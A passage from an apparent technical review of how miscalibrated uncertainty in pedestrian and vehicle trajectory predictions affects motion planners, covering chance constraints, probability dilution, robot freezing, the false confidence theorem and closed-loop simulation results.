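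In *CUQDS*, Huang, He and Miao describe the same problem in predictors of vehicle motion, whose variances can overfit the training data and become invalid when conditions change. They add a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases as a vehicle's past motion becomes less similar to the training data. They then use a form of conformal prediction to adjust the size of the predicted regions while the system runs.

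### One Gaussian for a choice between two actions

A single Gaussian fitted to people who either wait or cross can give a region that is too large or too small, depending on the share q who cross. The fitted mean lies between the two groups. If the groups end up far apart compared with the spread within each, the people who cross are √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from that mean.

If 30% of pedestrians cross, those who cross are 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This is well inside the 95% region, which extends to 2.45 standard deviations, but the region also includes a large empty area between the kerb and the far side. If 10% cross, they are 3 standard deviations from the mean and outside the region. If 3% cross, they are 5.7 standard deviations away, and the Gaussian probability of anyone being at least that far out is about one in ten million.

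A predictor that uses a single Gaussian looks better in an ordinary coverage check when crossing is rarer. If 3% of pedestrians cross, its 95% region contains about 97% of all pedestrians but misses everyone who steps into the road. More data would not help, because even the best-fitting single Gaussian has a 95% region that misses the people who cross. A mixture of Gaussians avoids the problem only if the network has learned to place one of its components in the road.

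### Ignorance left out of the covariance

A network's predicted covariance usually leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about whether the network is right, so it is too small. If pedestrians' positions vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 m and the predicted mean is uncertain by 0.3 m, the total standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 m. A 95% region computed from the 0.4 m alone would contain only 85% of positions.

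Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation*, used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the missing part of the uncertainty, which comes from limits in the training data. They ran the same network 30 times on the same pedestrian, switching off a random 20% of its weights each time, and used the spread of the 30 predicted paths as the estimate. The paths should spread further apart where the training data did less to determine the prediction.

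On the ETH recordings, an interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean should have contained about 95% of positions along each axis. Along the main direction of walking, the best of three networks reached about 90% for predictions of up to 3.2 seconds, and the best coverage for the longest predictions was about 80%. Coverage was even lower across the direction of walking. The shortfall is unsurprising because Nayak and colleagues trained the networks on squared error, so the intervals included uncertainty about the model but not the natural variation between people. The width of the intervals also depended on an arbitrary choice of how many weights to switch off, and they were considerably wider at 40% than at 20%.

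### Uncertainty that never reaches the predictor

Most predictors don't receive the uncertainty from detection and tracking, and according to *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* this often makes them overconfident. For example, if the tracker underestimates a pedestrian's speed by 0.3 m/s, a predictor that extends her path at the estimated speed will put her 1.4 m too far back after 4.8 seconds. A network trained only on clean tracks doesn't account for this error in its covariance.

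Errors that persist over several frames do the most harm, because they look like real movement and do not average out. Da Silva Martins and colleagues therefore train with simulated tracking errors that drift over time, and they base the sizes of these errors on a real tracker's mistakes.

Other studies of imperfect tracks measure accuracy, but not whether the stated uncertainty grows when accuracy falls. *ObsBridge* (2026) notes that recent pedestrian predictors get worse when the history seen from a moving camera is incomplete or corrupted. *Mind the Noise* (2026) added position errors to part of a road user's track and compared the six paths a predictor then produced. With errors of 0.1 m, the paths stayed close to the true one, but with errors of up to 2 m, some ran off the road.

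Uncertainty about classification is lost in a similar way. A detector might give a distant figure a 60% probability of being a pedestrian and 40% of being a cyclist, but the predictor usually receives only the label "pedestrian", so it leaves out the faster paths a cyclist could take. Labels can also change from moment to moment, as they did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) lists 45 kinds of switch between classes in one driving dataset and introduces HAICU, a predictor that takes the full set of class probabilities at every past moment.

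*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares HAICU, which receives class probabilities, with Trajectron++, which has the same basic network but does not receive them. On driving data that included those probabilities, HAICU predicted narrower distributions and still had the better log loss, at −1.48 against −1.14 over 3 seconds and 1.72 against 3.20 over 8 seconds. Its average calibration error was higher over 3 seconds (0.20 against 0.16) and lower over 8 seconds (0.14 against 0.16), so calibration did not clearly improve. Shah and colleagues consider both predictors underconfident. Class probabilities evidently contain useful information, but this comparison does not show that leaving them out makes regions too small.

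The calibration score is also a poor guide to safety. For 3-second predictions, a constant-velocity model had the best score, 0.14, even though its predicted standard deviation was 14 cm at every future moment, its average error was 1.29 m, and its log loss was 199.

Shah and colleagues then connected the predictors to a model predictive control planner in nuPlan, a driving simulation in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car. Using 8-second predictions, the planner scored 0.79 overall with HAICU, 0.72 with constant velocity and 0.55 with Trajectron++. The average time to collision was 2.52 seconds with HAICU and 1.19 seconds with Trajectron++, though with wide margins of error. In one recorded scene, Trajectron++ failed to predict that a vehicle behind the car might turn right, so the planner left that direction unprotected. HAICU gave the turn an increasing probability as the vehicle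 approached the junction.

This result is weaker evidence for passing on class uncertainty than it appears, because nuPlan provides no class probabilities for HAICU to use. HAICU's better score must come from some other difference between the two trained networks. Shah and colleagues attribute the better score to its better predicted distributions, since its log loss on nuPlan was lower, although its position errors were larger. Also, the moving road users that the planner avoided were vehicles, not pedestrians.

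Shah and colleagues also tested whether resizing the regions could make up for a poor predictor, multiplying every covariance by a factor between ¼ and 5. HAICU's score varied from 0.64 to 0.77 and was best at ⅓, which fits their view that its regions were too large. Trajectron++ never scored above 0.58. Scaling does not move a region that is in the wrong place, and enlarging it enough to cover the missed turn also blocks much of the road.

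### Children and older adults

Predictions are likely to be overconfident for people who are rare in the training data. *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges in Connected Vehicle-Infrastructure-Pedestrian Systems* (Xu and Wang, 2025) compared prediction errors by age in three sets of video filmed from cars (JAAD, PIE and TITAN). Each predictor observed a person for half a second and predicted the next 1.5 seconds.

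For one predictor, BiTraP-D, the mean squared error was 23% higher for children under 15 than for adults on JAAD, 217% higher on PIE and 25% higher on TITAN. For another, SGNet, the errors on PIE were 254% higher for children and 42% higher for people aged 65 and over. The differences between older and younger adults on PIE and TITAN were statistically significant, but those for children often were not, because children made up only 0.9% of the pedestrians in PIE, or about 17, and 1.4% in TITAN. A few very large errors can dominate the average for such a small group.

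The pattern also has exceptions on JAAD, where all three predictors tested were more accurate for older adults than for other adults, even after Xu and Wang retrained them using only people with age labels. Xu and Wang attribute this mainly to chance and to the particular people in the sample. The third predictor, BiTraP-NP, had its highest JAAD errors for adults, although it was scored on the best of 20 paths. All the errors are measured in image pixels, so the same physical error is larger for a person near the camera than for one farther away.

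The danger from the extra error depends on the predicted spread. A mean squared error 217% higher corresponds to a typical error 1.78 times as large. If a predictor were calibrated for adults and predicted the same spread for children, its 95% regions would contain about 61% of the children. Widening the spread by the same factor would keep coverage at 95%, but the car would have to keep farther away. Xu and Wang did not measure coverage, so their results do not show which happens.

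Children are also harder to detect. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found a 20.14% higher rate of failed detections for children than for adults, possibly because children appear smaller in the image. The predictor may therefore receive a child's track late or with gaps, so its predictions for children can suffer from tracking errors as well as a shortage of examples. The 17 or so children in PIE might be enough to reveal that a predictor is badly overconfident, but they are far too few to show that its regions rarely miss a child.

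## How the planner turns a predicted region into a safety margin

For every path it considers, a planner compares where the car would be with where each pedestrian might be at the same moment. How close the car can safely come depends on two quantities. The first is the contact distance, R, which is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian when they touch, treating both as discs. The second is the spread of the pedestrian's position relative to the car, which includes the error in the car's estimate of its own position. Du Toit and Burdick, in *Probabilistic Collision Checking with Chance Constraints*, show that the covariances of the two positions add if the errors are independent and Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m for the pedestrian and 0.1 m for the car, the combined standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.41 m, so the pedestrian's uncertainty usually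 accounts for most of the total.

### Forbidden ground, chance constraints and distance costs

The simplest planners treat the region as forbidden ground. The car's centre must stay at least R plus the radius of the region away from the predicted position, which for a round 95% region means

distance ≥ R + 2.45s.

*Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2021) describes planners that enlarge the robot and the obstacles to allow for uncertainty, most often by three standard deviations. This method is cautious if the predicted covariance is right. A car driving along the edge of a 95% region has at most a 0.7% chance of hitting the pedestrian at that moment, because most of the 5% of pedestrians outside the region are not on the car's side. If the true standard deviation is twice the predicted one, that bound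 rises to 11%.

Suppose the stated s is 0.4 m and should be 0.8 m. The region then reaches 0.98 m from the predicted position instead of 1.96 m, and the car passes about a metre closer. If there is 1.5 m of free space beside the region's centre, the planner drives through at full speed when it should slow down or wait. Braking also starts late, because a forbidden region has no effect until it touches the car's path. If the predicted position moves toward the lane at 1 m per second, the smaller region touches the path about a second later than the larger one would, and at 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 m in that second.

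A chance constraint works with the probability of collision, P, and requires P ≤ δ, where δ is a fixed limit such as 1%. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, used bounds on this probability to plan paths for an aircraft around obstacles. The exact value is the share of the predicted Gaussian that lies within R of the car, and no short formula gives it. Many planners therefore replace the disc of radius R with everything beyond a straight line, for instance the line along the side of the car. As *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the problem then has only one dimension, and the answer is an upper bound on the risk as long as the line has the whole disc on its far side. The constraint becomes

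margin ≥ z × √(aᵀΣa),

where the margin is the distance from the predicted position to the line, a is the direction at right angles to the line, and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share δ in one tail of a normal distribution (2.33 for 1%). Only the spread in direction a matters. For someone whose position has a standard deviation of 0.8 m along the pavement and 0.3 m across it, a car driving parallel to the pavement needs a margin of 0.70 m. A car turning across the pavement in front of them needs 1.86 m.

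The margin is proportional to the predicted spread, so halving the spread halves the passing distance. The spread also affects speed because it grows with time. Suppose the sideways spread really grows by 0.4 m for each second ahead, but the predicted growth is 0.2 m, and the planned margin is 1.5 m. With the correct figure, the car can commit to passing under the 1% limit only once it is within 1.6 seconds of the person, or 22 m at 50 km/h. With the predicted figure, it can commit at 3.2 seconds, or 45 m. Between those two points, the car should be slow enough to stop before it reaches the person, but the planner keeps its speed because the predicted spread is too small.

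The third method adds a cost that falls as the Mahalanobis distance between the robot and a pedestrian's predicted position rises. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues add Q/d for each pedestrian at each step of the plan, where d is that distance and Q is a fixed weight. The planner minimises the sum of this cost, the control effort and the remaining distance to the goal. If the prediction has the same standard deviation s in every direction, the cost at distance r is Qs/r. When the stated s is half the real one, a person has to be half as far away to produce the same cost, so slowing down becomes worthwhile later.

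How much closer the car passes depends on the other terms in the planner's total cost. If the preferred path runs straight through the predicted position, and the cost of leaving it grows with the square of the detour, the best passing distance is proportional to the cube root of s. Halving s then brings the car 21% closer, whereas it shrinks the margin in a chance constraint by 50%. A cost is less sensitive to a wrong covariance, but it sets no limit on how close the car can pass, so a large enough gain in travel time can outweigh it. Because the planner adds up the cost at each time step, passing the pedestrian faster can even lower the total.

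Planners often combine these methods. Serfling and colleagues add the predicted risk to the cost of each sampled path and reject any path whose risk exceeds a limit. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues use the distance cost together with a chance constraint and a fixed minimum distance.

### When the real spread is twice the stated one

For example, when a car passes a pedestrian on a straight road, the predictor might output a standard deviation of 0.4 m for the person's sideways position when the real figure is 0.8 m. For a 1% limit, the planner sets a margin of 2.33 × 0.4, or 0.93 m. That margin is only 1.16 real standard deviations, and 12% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

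| Risk limit | Margin the planner sets | Real risk | Real risk divided by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 m | 12% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 1.24 m | 6% | 61 |
| 0.01% | 1.49 m | 3% | about 315 |

The factor by which the real risk exceeds the stated risk grows as the limit gets stricter, as it does for the miss rates of whole regions. Tightening the limit a hundredfold cuts the real risk only from 12% to 3%. This is because of the shape of the Gaussian tail. At z stated standard deviations, the stated risk falls roughly as e^(−z²/2) and the real risk roughly as e^(−z²/8), so their ratio grows with z. To bring the real risk down to 1%, the planner would need a margin of 1.86 m, which corresponds to a stated limit of about one in 600,000.

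Planners often apply a stricter limit at each step than the one their designers have in mind, because the designers' limit covers the whole plan. Du Toit and Burdick use the rule that the chance of at least one collision is no larger than the sum of the chances at each step. If a 1% limit is shared equally among 12 steps, each step gets 0.083%. With the spreads above, the margin is 1.26 m, and the real risk at each step is 5.8%, about 70 times the limit for that step.

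These figures are upper bounds on the collision rate, since someone who crosses the line of the car's side may still be in front of or behind the car. Adding the risks of neighbouring steps also counts much of the same danger more than once. Serfling and colleagues cite several studies in which planners with chance constraints collided much less often than their limits allowed. Such a gap can hide an overconfident predictor. If the calculation overstates the risk tenfold and the predictor's small covariance understates it tenfold, the collision rate will match the limit, but reducing only one of these errors later will move the rate away from it.

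### How the optimiser finds the errors

A planner minimises travel time or effort, so it moves the path towards the predicted region until a constraint stops it. The car therefore tends to pass at the smallest margin allowed, and the real risks in the table are the ones it normally runs. A human driver might leave some extra room out of habit, but a planner leaves none unless its cost function rewards it.

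Choosing among several gaps makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner with a 1% risk limit has ten gaps between people to choose from, each with a real risk of 5%. Each prediction has a 90% chance of giving the correct spread, in which case the planner calculates a risk of 5% and rejects the gap. In the other 10% of cases, the predicted spread is half the real one. The planner then calculates a margin of 3.29 standard deviations instead of the real 1.645, and a risk of 0.05%. The chance that at least one of the ten gaps looks this safe is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The planner drives through whenever that happens, and every gap it accepts has an underestimated spread.

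An ordinary coverage test would hardly reveal this, because the 95% regions would contain about 91% of pedestrians' positions across all predictions. For predictions beside the gaps the car uses, the regions would contain only 53%.

Errors in the predicted mean have the same effect. Suppose two gaps are equally wide, and the error in each width estimate has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the planner picks the gap that looks wider, it overestimates that gap's width by 0.28 m on average. With ten such gaps, the average overestimate is 0.77 m. More alternatives normally improve a plan, but they also make the planner more likely to pick a gap because its width was overestimated.

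Choosing among gaps would do no harm if the stated risk were right for each kind of situation the planner can tell apart, so that gaps with a stated risk of 1% led to collisions 1% of the time, whatever the alternatives looked like. Coverage that is correct only on average does not ensure this. When testers compute coverage separately for people near the car's path, they should therefore use the paths the planner chose, not those it rejected.

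### What replanning repairs

Model predictive control limits the effect of prediction errors, because the car never carries out a whole plan. Twenty times a second, the planner in Serfling and colleagues' simulations samples 400 control sequences and applies only the first command of the result. If a pedestrian is half a metre closer to the road than predicted, the next plan starts from the new position. Errors also shrink as the car approaches. If the spread grows by 0.4 m per second, it is 1.2 m for a pedestrian three seconds away and 0.4 m for one a second away. Most plans that would have ended in a collision are replaced in time, so a 1% limit on a plan for the next few seconds doesn't mean that the car hits one pedestrian in a hundred.

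Replanning corrects the predicted position but not the covariance. If a predictor's spread is half the real one, it will be too small again at every update, and the car will keep approaching at a speed that suits the smaller region. The next plan can help only if some manoeuvre can still avoid a collision. Du Toit and Burdick mention "inevitable collision states", from which no sequence of actions can do so. A car with no room to swerve enters such a state when its stopping distance exceeds its distance to the pedestrian.

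With a delay of 0.4 seconds before the brakes act and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs 19.3 m to stop from 50 km/h and 8.3 m from 30 km/h. If someone steps into the lane 15 m ahead, the car travelling at 30 km/h stops 6.7 m before reaching them. The car travelling at 50 km/h is still moving at 28 km/h when it reaches them, even if its planner receives the correct position at once and brakes as hard as it can. Emergency braking can reduce the speed of the impact, but the mistake was the earlier decision to arrive at 50 km/h, which the planner based on the region predicted at that time.

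Replanning therefore works well for prediction errors that appear gradually, such as when a person drifts towards the kerb over several seconds, but it does little for errors that appear late. To guard against late errors, a plan has to keep the car able to stop until the person can no longer reach the car's path. How long the car must remain able to stop depends on the size of the predicted region.

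### Freezing when every region grows

If the predicted regions seem too small, enlarging all of them can leave the car with no acceptable path. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the "freezing robot" problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose two people stand on opposite sides of a narrow street, 4 m apart, and the car is 1.8 m wide. That leaves 2.2 m for their two 95% regions, which are circles of radius 2.45s, where s is the stated spread. The car can pass between the regions only if s is at most 0.45 m. It fits at a spread of 0.4 m but not at 0.8 m, even though both people may be standing still.

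A stationary vehicle isn't automatically safe. *Frozone* (2020), which presents a navigation method for robots in crowds, points out that a robot that halts or oscillates in front of people can still end up in a collision. On a road, a car that stops for no visible reason also endangers the traffic behind it.

Smaller regions would not always prevent freezing. Trautman and Krause conclude that predictive uncertainty has little to do with it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies growing uncertainty as one cause, since the combined regions of many people can block every path, but also concludes that even perfect knowledge of where each person will go would not solve the problem on its own. A dense crowd may have no gap that stays open by itself. People get through because others move slightly to let them pass, and a planner cannot find such a path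 if it predicts everyone else's path without considering its own. On a street with few pedestrians, oversized regions are the more likely cause of freezing.

Trautman and Krause's answer is to predict the people and the robot together. In their approach the probability of a whole set of future paths, one for each person and one for the robot, has the form

joint probability ∝ (probability of each path taken alone) × (interaction term),

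where the interaction term is close to zero if any two of the paths come too near each other. The planner then looks for a likely combination, such as one in which the robot moves ahead and two people each shift a little to the side. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) learns the interaction from recordings that show how people adjust their movement to the crowd around them.

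In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a planner of this type in 488 runs among real people. At densities near one person per square metre, it performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. In the same study, a planner without a cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler reactive method failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

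The method works only if people make room. Under Du Toit and Burdick's formula for dependent positions, the variance of the distance between the robot and the person along one axis is 2s²(1 − ρ), where s is the standard deviation of each position and ρ is the correlation between them. With s = 0.4 m and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the distance is 0.40 m. If the person hasn't noticed the car and does not respond, the correlation is zero and the standard deviation is 0.57 m. The planner then underestimates the uncertainty by a factor of 1.4. This error affects people who are looking at a phone, cannot see the car, or are too young to judge it.

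The evidence comes from a robot moving among people on foot, who lose little by stepping aside. A car is faster and far more dangerous, and pedestrians have priority at many crossings. Some pedestrians will give way to a car because it is dangerous, but a planner that relies on this is using the threat of a collision to clear its path.

### Probability dilution

Enlarging the regions can also have the opposite effect and let the car drive closer. This happens in planners that compute the collision probability over a limited area around the vehicle. Du Toit and Burdick approximate that probability as the predicted density at the vehicle's position multiplied by the area of its footprint, A. For a round prediction at distance r the rule is

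A × (1/(2πs²)) × e^(−r²/(2s²)) ≤ p,

where p is the risk limit. Dividing by the first two factors gives e^(−r²/(2s²)) ≤ 2πs²p/A, and taking logarithms gives the keep-out distance:

r² ≥ −2s² ln(2πs²p/A).

As the spread s increases, the factor s² in front of the logarithm increases the distance, while the logarithm itself reduces it. The s² factor has the larger effect when s is small. A larger s also spreads the same total probability over more ground, so less of it falls on the footprint, an effect called probability dilution. Once 2πs²p/A reaches 1, the density is at or below the limit everywhere, and the rule allows the vehicle to drive over the predicted position.

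Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues use this rule with p = 0.2. They model the robot and each pedestrian as a disc with a radius of 0.2 m, so two discs touch when their centres are 0.4 m apart, and A is π × 0.4², or 0.50 m². The table compares the rule with the exact probability for the same discs.

| Stated spread s | Keep-out distance from the rule | Keep-out distance from the exact probability |
|---|---|---|
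| 0.1 m | 0.27 m | 0.47 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.43 m | 0.52 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.52 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.54 m | 0.53 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.48 m | 0.43 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.28 m | none |
| 0.7 m | none | none |

The distance the rule requires peaks at 0.54 m when s is about 0.38 m and falls to zero at 0.63 m. An engineer who doubled a stated spread of 0.35 m to 0.70 m as a precaution would therefore remove the constraint. The exact probability gives the same pattern, with the distance reaching zero at 0.60 m, so the approximation does not cause the dilution.

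The approximation itself is inaccurate at small spreads because it assumes that the density is the same over the whole footprint, which is reasonable only if the footprint is small compared with the spread. According to *Fast and Bounded Probabilistic Collision Detection in Dynamic Environments* (2016), the approximate probability can be much lower than the exact one when the covariance is small. At s = 0.1 m, the rule accepts a distance of 0.27 m, at which the two discs already overlap if the prediction is right. The real probability of collision is then about 87% instead of 20%. Du Toit and Burdick measured smaller errors for larger spreads. With a combined spread of 1.41 m and a 1% limit, their ellipse was 3% too small for a robot with a radius of 0.3 m and 10% too small for one with a radius of 1 m.

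The rule fails for a car, because a footprint of about 8 m² and a spread of 0.4 m give a "probability" of 8 at the predicted position. Dilution is less of a problem for a car with a strict limit than for a small robot with a loose one. If we treat the car as a disc of the same area and use the exact probability, a 1% limit stops having any effect only when the spread exceeds about 11 m. A 20% limit stops having any effect at 2.4 m, a spread that a prediction several seconds ahead can reach.

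Dilution does not occur with other ways of using the region. The forbidden area grows with s, and so does the distance penalty Qs/r. The margin from the straight-line form of the chance constraint also grows, because the area beyond a line has no outer limit and a wider spread always puts more probability there. Two planners with the same stated limit can therefore react in opposite ways to a larger covariance, depending on how they calculate the risk. Serfling and colleagues produced both freezing and dilution in simulation by inflating the stated uncertainty.

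A fixed minimum distance gives protection when the chance constraint weakens. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues require at least 0.8 m between the robot and each predicted position, which is the sum of the two radii plus 0.4 m. For a round prediction, their chance constraint requires at most 0.54 m, so it never determines the distance, and the covariance affects the path only through the distance cost. The constraint can exceed the minimum when the prediction is long and narrow. With standard deviations of 0.8 m and 0.1 m, for example, it requires 1.44 m along the longer axis. However, the minimum is measured from the predicted position, so it does not protect a person who is actually a metre from that position.

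### The false confidence theorem

Engineers who track satellites encountered probability dilution before robot designers did. They estimate where two objects will be at their closest approach and compute the probability that they will collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) show in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that if the spread of the position estimates is ten times the objects' combined radius, the computed probability of a safe pass is at least 99.5% whatever the data, even if the objects are about to collide.

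A low alarm threshold helps less as the spread grows. A group at NASA treated any computed probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the spread is ten times the combined radius and 65% when it is twenty times. Beyond about 34 times it catches none, because the computed probability can no longer reach the threshold.

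Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a general result, the false confidence theorem. The theorem applies to any method that uses data to spread probability smoothly over the possible values of a fixed but unknown quantity. For any level of belief and any frequency, both below 100%, there is a false statement about the quantity to which the method assigns at least that much belief at least that often.

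Suppose a method describes an object's position with a round Gaussian that has a standard deviation of 1 m. Its density is never above 0.159 per square metre, so a disc with a radius of 14 cm contains at most 1% of the probability, wherever the Gaussian is centred. If the disc is centred on the object's true position, the statement "the object is outside this disc" is false, but the method assigns it a probability of at least 99%.

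Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, reports that statisticians have mostly not been alarmed, partly because the existence of such statements is in a sense obvious. One can always draw a tiny disc around the truth, and the false statement that the truth lies outside it will receive a high probability. This matters for collision avoidance because "no collision" has the same form, since it says that an object is outside a small area around the vehicle. Martin proves that, for Gaussian errors and no prior information, false confidence affects statements that something lies outside a convex area when its true position is on the edge of that area. In a two-dimensional example where the area's radius and the spread are both 1, the false statement always receives a probability above 60%. Statements about which side of a straight line something is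 on don't have this problem, which agrees with the behaviour of the straight-line chance constraint.

Several replies accept the calculation but dispute what it means. *Space Oddity?* (2021) argues that the paradox disappears once we distinguish the collision probability from an estimate of it, and finds that the usual estimate is biased downwards. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, explain that random errors make two objects look farther apart, on average, than they are. They simulated 10,000 predictions for objects on an exact collision course, with a combined radius of 10 m and a spread of 100 m. In 2% of cases the computed probability was below one in 10,000, a common threshold for ignoring an encounter. Treating that threshold as the chance of missing a collision would therefore understate the chance by a factor of 200.

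Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, still use a probability-like curve, but construct it directly for the distance between the objects so that its intervals have the right coverage. They simulated two satellites that were just close enough to collide. The ordinary calculation gave a safe pass a higher probability as the noise increased, while their method gave a safe pass more than 95% confidence in only 5% of cases. Carpenter and colleagues instead use a statistical test, in which they assume that the objects will collide and declare the encounter safe only if the data contradict this strongly enough. Balch and colleagues propose manoeuvring whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids of the two satellites overlap. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, this keeps the collision rate below 0.23% if the covariances are right.

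When the objects are small, Carpenter and colleagues' test reduces to checking whether the vehicle is outside a region of the chosen level around the predicted position. A planner that keeps the vehicle out of predicted regions already does this. Poor data make the region larger and the rule stricter, so the planner avoids dilution but is prone to freezing.

Whether the theorem applies to pedestrians depends on where the spread comes from. A satellite's orbit is fixed, and the spread reflects only our poor knowledge of it. The spread for pedestrians includes real variation between people, and if the prediction matches that variation, a wide spread means that any one person is less likely to be in front of the car. Balch and colleagues make the same point with a satellite whose faulty thruster pushes it in a random direction, which lowers the actual chance of a collision. *A possibility-theoretic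 solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) gives the general condition that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) likewise treats false confidence as the result of a wrong prior.

A pedestrian predictor can come close to meeting this condition, because engineers can compare its probabilities with what many people did. The part of the covariance that comes from error in measuring a person's position does not meet the condition if the system treats every position as equally likely beforehand. Neither does any part that an engineer has added for caution. Suppose pedestrians' behaviour accounts for a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and a safety factor raises the stated figure to 0.8 m. In the small robot's planner, with its 20% limit, the constraint disappears, although pedestrians' behaviour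 varies no more than before.

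## Experiments that fed planners miscalibrated predictions

A planner that uses prediction regions that are too small is likely to drive closer to people and hit them more often than its risk limit allows. Testing this requires a closed loop, in which the planner controls the vehicle and each decision affects what it faces next. Shah and colleagues explain that in an open-loop test, the vehicle returns to its recorded position at every step, so the effects of a bad decision never build up. The few closed-loop experiments that compare different calibrations mostly use small simulated robots.

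### Four predictors trained with two losses

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues placed a small simulated robot in the ETH and UCY recordings and used a model predictive control planner to steer it across the scene at up to 3 m/s. They tested the planner with four predictors: Social-LSTM, DSTIGCN, VLSTM (a simpler recurrent network), and Social-STGCNN (an older graph network). Each predictor was trained once with the ordinary log loss and once with the chi-squared matching loss. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, first with the log loss and then with chi-squared matching.

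| Predictor | ETH (44 runs) | HOTEL (64 runs) | ZARA (108 runs) | UNIV (52 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 16 → 9 | 9 → 11 | 18 → 11 | 17 → 10 |
| Social-LSTM | 9 → 16 | 5 → 9 | 16 → 12 | 15 → 13 |
| Social-STGCNN | 5 → 7 | 20 → 14 | 22 → 20 | 29 → 15 |
| DSTIGCN | 20 → 9 | 6 → 9 | 15 → 15 | 23 → 21 |

The collision rate fell in ten of the sixteen pairs, rose in five and stayed the same in one. If the loss made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. The largest fall, for Social-STGCNN on UNIV, was from 15 collisions to 8. The largest rise, for Social-LSTM on ETH, was from 4 to 7, even though the new loss made that predictor more accurate and raised the coverage of its three-standard-deviation regions from 82% to 90%.

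A single run changes the collision rate by 2.3 percentage points on ETH and 0.9 on ZARA. The runs also aren't independent, because the robot crosses each 16-second excerpt by four different routes, so the 52 runs on UNIV come from only 13 excerpts. Over all scenes and predictors, the percentages correspond to about 168 collisions (15.7%) with the log loss and 140 (13.1%) with the new one, out of 1,072 runs each.

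On HOTEL, collision rates rose and fell with coverage for all four predictors, whereas they should fall as coverage improves if better calibration prevents collisions. The coverage of the three-standard-deviation regions rose for three predictors (from 82% to 92% for VLSTM, for example), and so did their collision rates. For Social-STGCNN, coverage fell from 97% to 82% and collisions fell too. The number of collisions changed by between one and four runs out of 64, so these changes may be noise, but noise of that size could also explain many of the favourable results. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues suggest that only substantial improvements in calibration help the planner, but the largest relative improvement, a 77% smaller calibration gap for DSTIGCN on UNIV, was accompanied by a fall from 12 collisions to 11.

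The results for time spent close to people support the new loss somewhat more strongly. With the new loss, the robot spent a smaller share of its time within 0.6 m of a pedestrian in 14 of the 16 pairs. Some of that reduction comes from longer runs, because waiting at a distance adds time without adding intrusions. Multiplying each share by the average travel time gives fewer seconds close to people in 10 of the 16 pairs.

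Travel took longer in 13 of the 16 pairs. On ZARA, the robot needed 37% more time with VLSTM and 38% more with Social-LSTM. With DSTIGCN on ETH, travel time doubled and collisions fell from 20% to 9%, even though the average prediction error rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m. Predictions that are three metres off are too inaccurate to steer by, so the wider regions probably reduced collisions by slowing the robot down everywhere.

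This experiment also provides limited evidence about risk limits because the planner's fixed minimum distance of 0.8 m usually exceeds the distance the chance constraint requires. Calibration therefore acted mainly through the distance cost. The constraint can require more than 0.8 m only if the predicted spread is more than 2.2 times as long as it is wide. For example, with standard deviations of 0.8 m along the direction of walking and 0.3 m across it, the constraint requires 0.81 m ahead of and behind the person and 0.30 m to each side.

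Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues describe no model of how pedestrians respond to the robot. The pedestrians apparently follow paths recorded with no robot present, so they would walk straight into a stopped robot. Real pedestrians would have prevented some of these collisions by stepping aside. The robot also dodges poorly because it can turn by only 0.2 radians per second. At 1 m/s, it needs more than two seconds to move half a metre sideways.

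### A car-sized vehicle in a shared space

In *Uncertainty-Aware DRL for Autonomous Vehicle Crowd Navigation in Shared Space*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024) simulated something closer to a car, a vehicle with a radius of 1 m and a top speed of 15 km/h, using recordings from a space in Hamburg that pedestrians and vehicles share. They trained one predictor in two ways. With the log loss alone, its regions at one, two and three standard deviations contained 16%, 40% and 57% of positions, so real errors were roughly twice the stated spread. With an added penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, the regions contained 83%, 95% and 98%. The average errors were almost identical, at 0.34 m and 0.33 m, so this comparison separates calibration from accuracy better than those on ETH and UCY.

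Both versions supplied predictions to an MPC planner that limited the probability of collision to 10%. The vehicle collided in 9% of runs when the planner used the narrow regions and in 5% when it used the wide ones. There were only about 60 test runs, so the difference is roughly five collisions against three. A planner that ignored the covariance and kept a fixed distance from each predicted position collided in 7% of runs.

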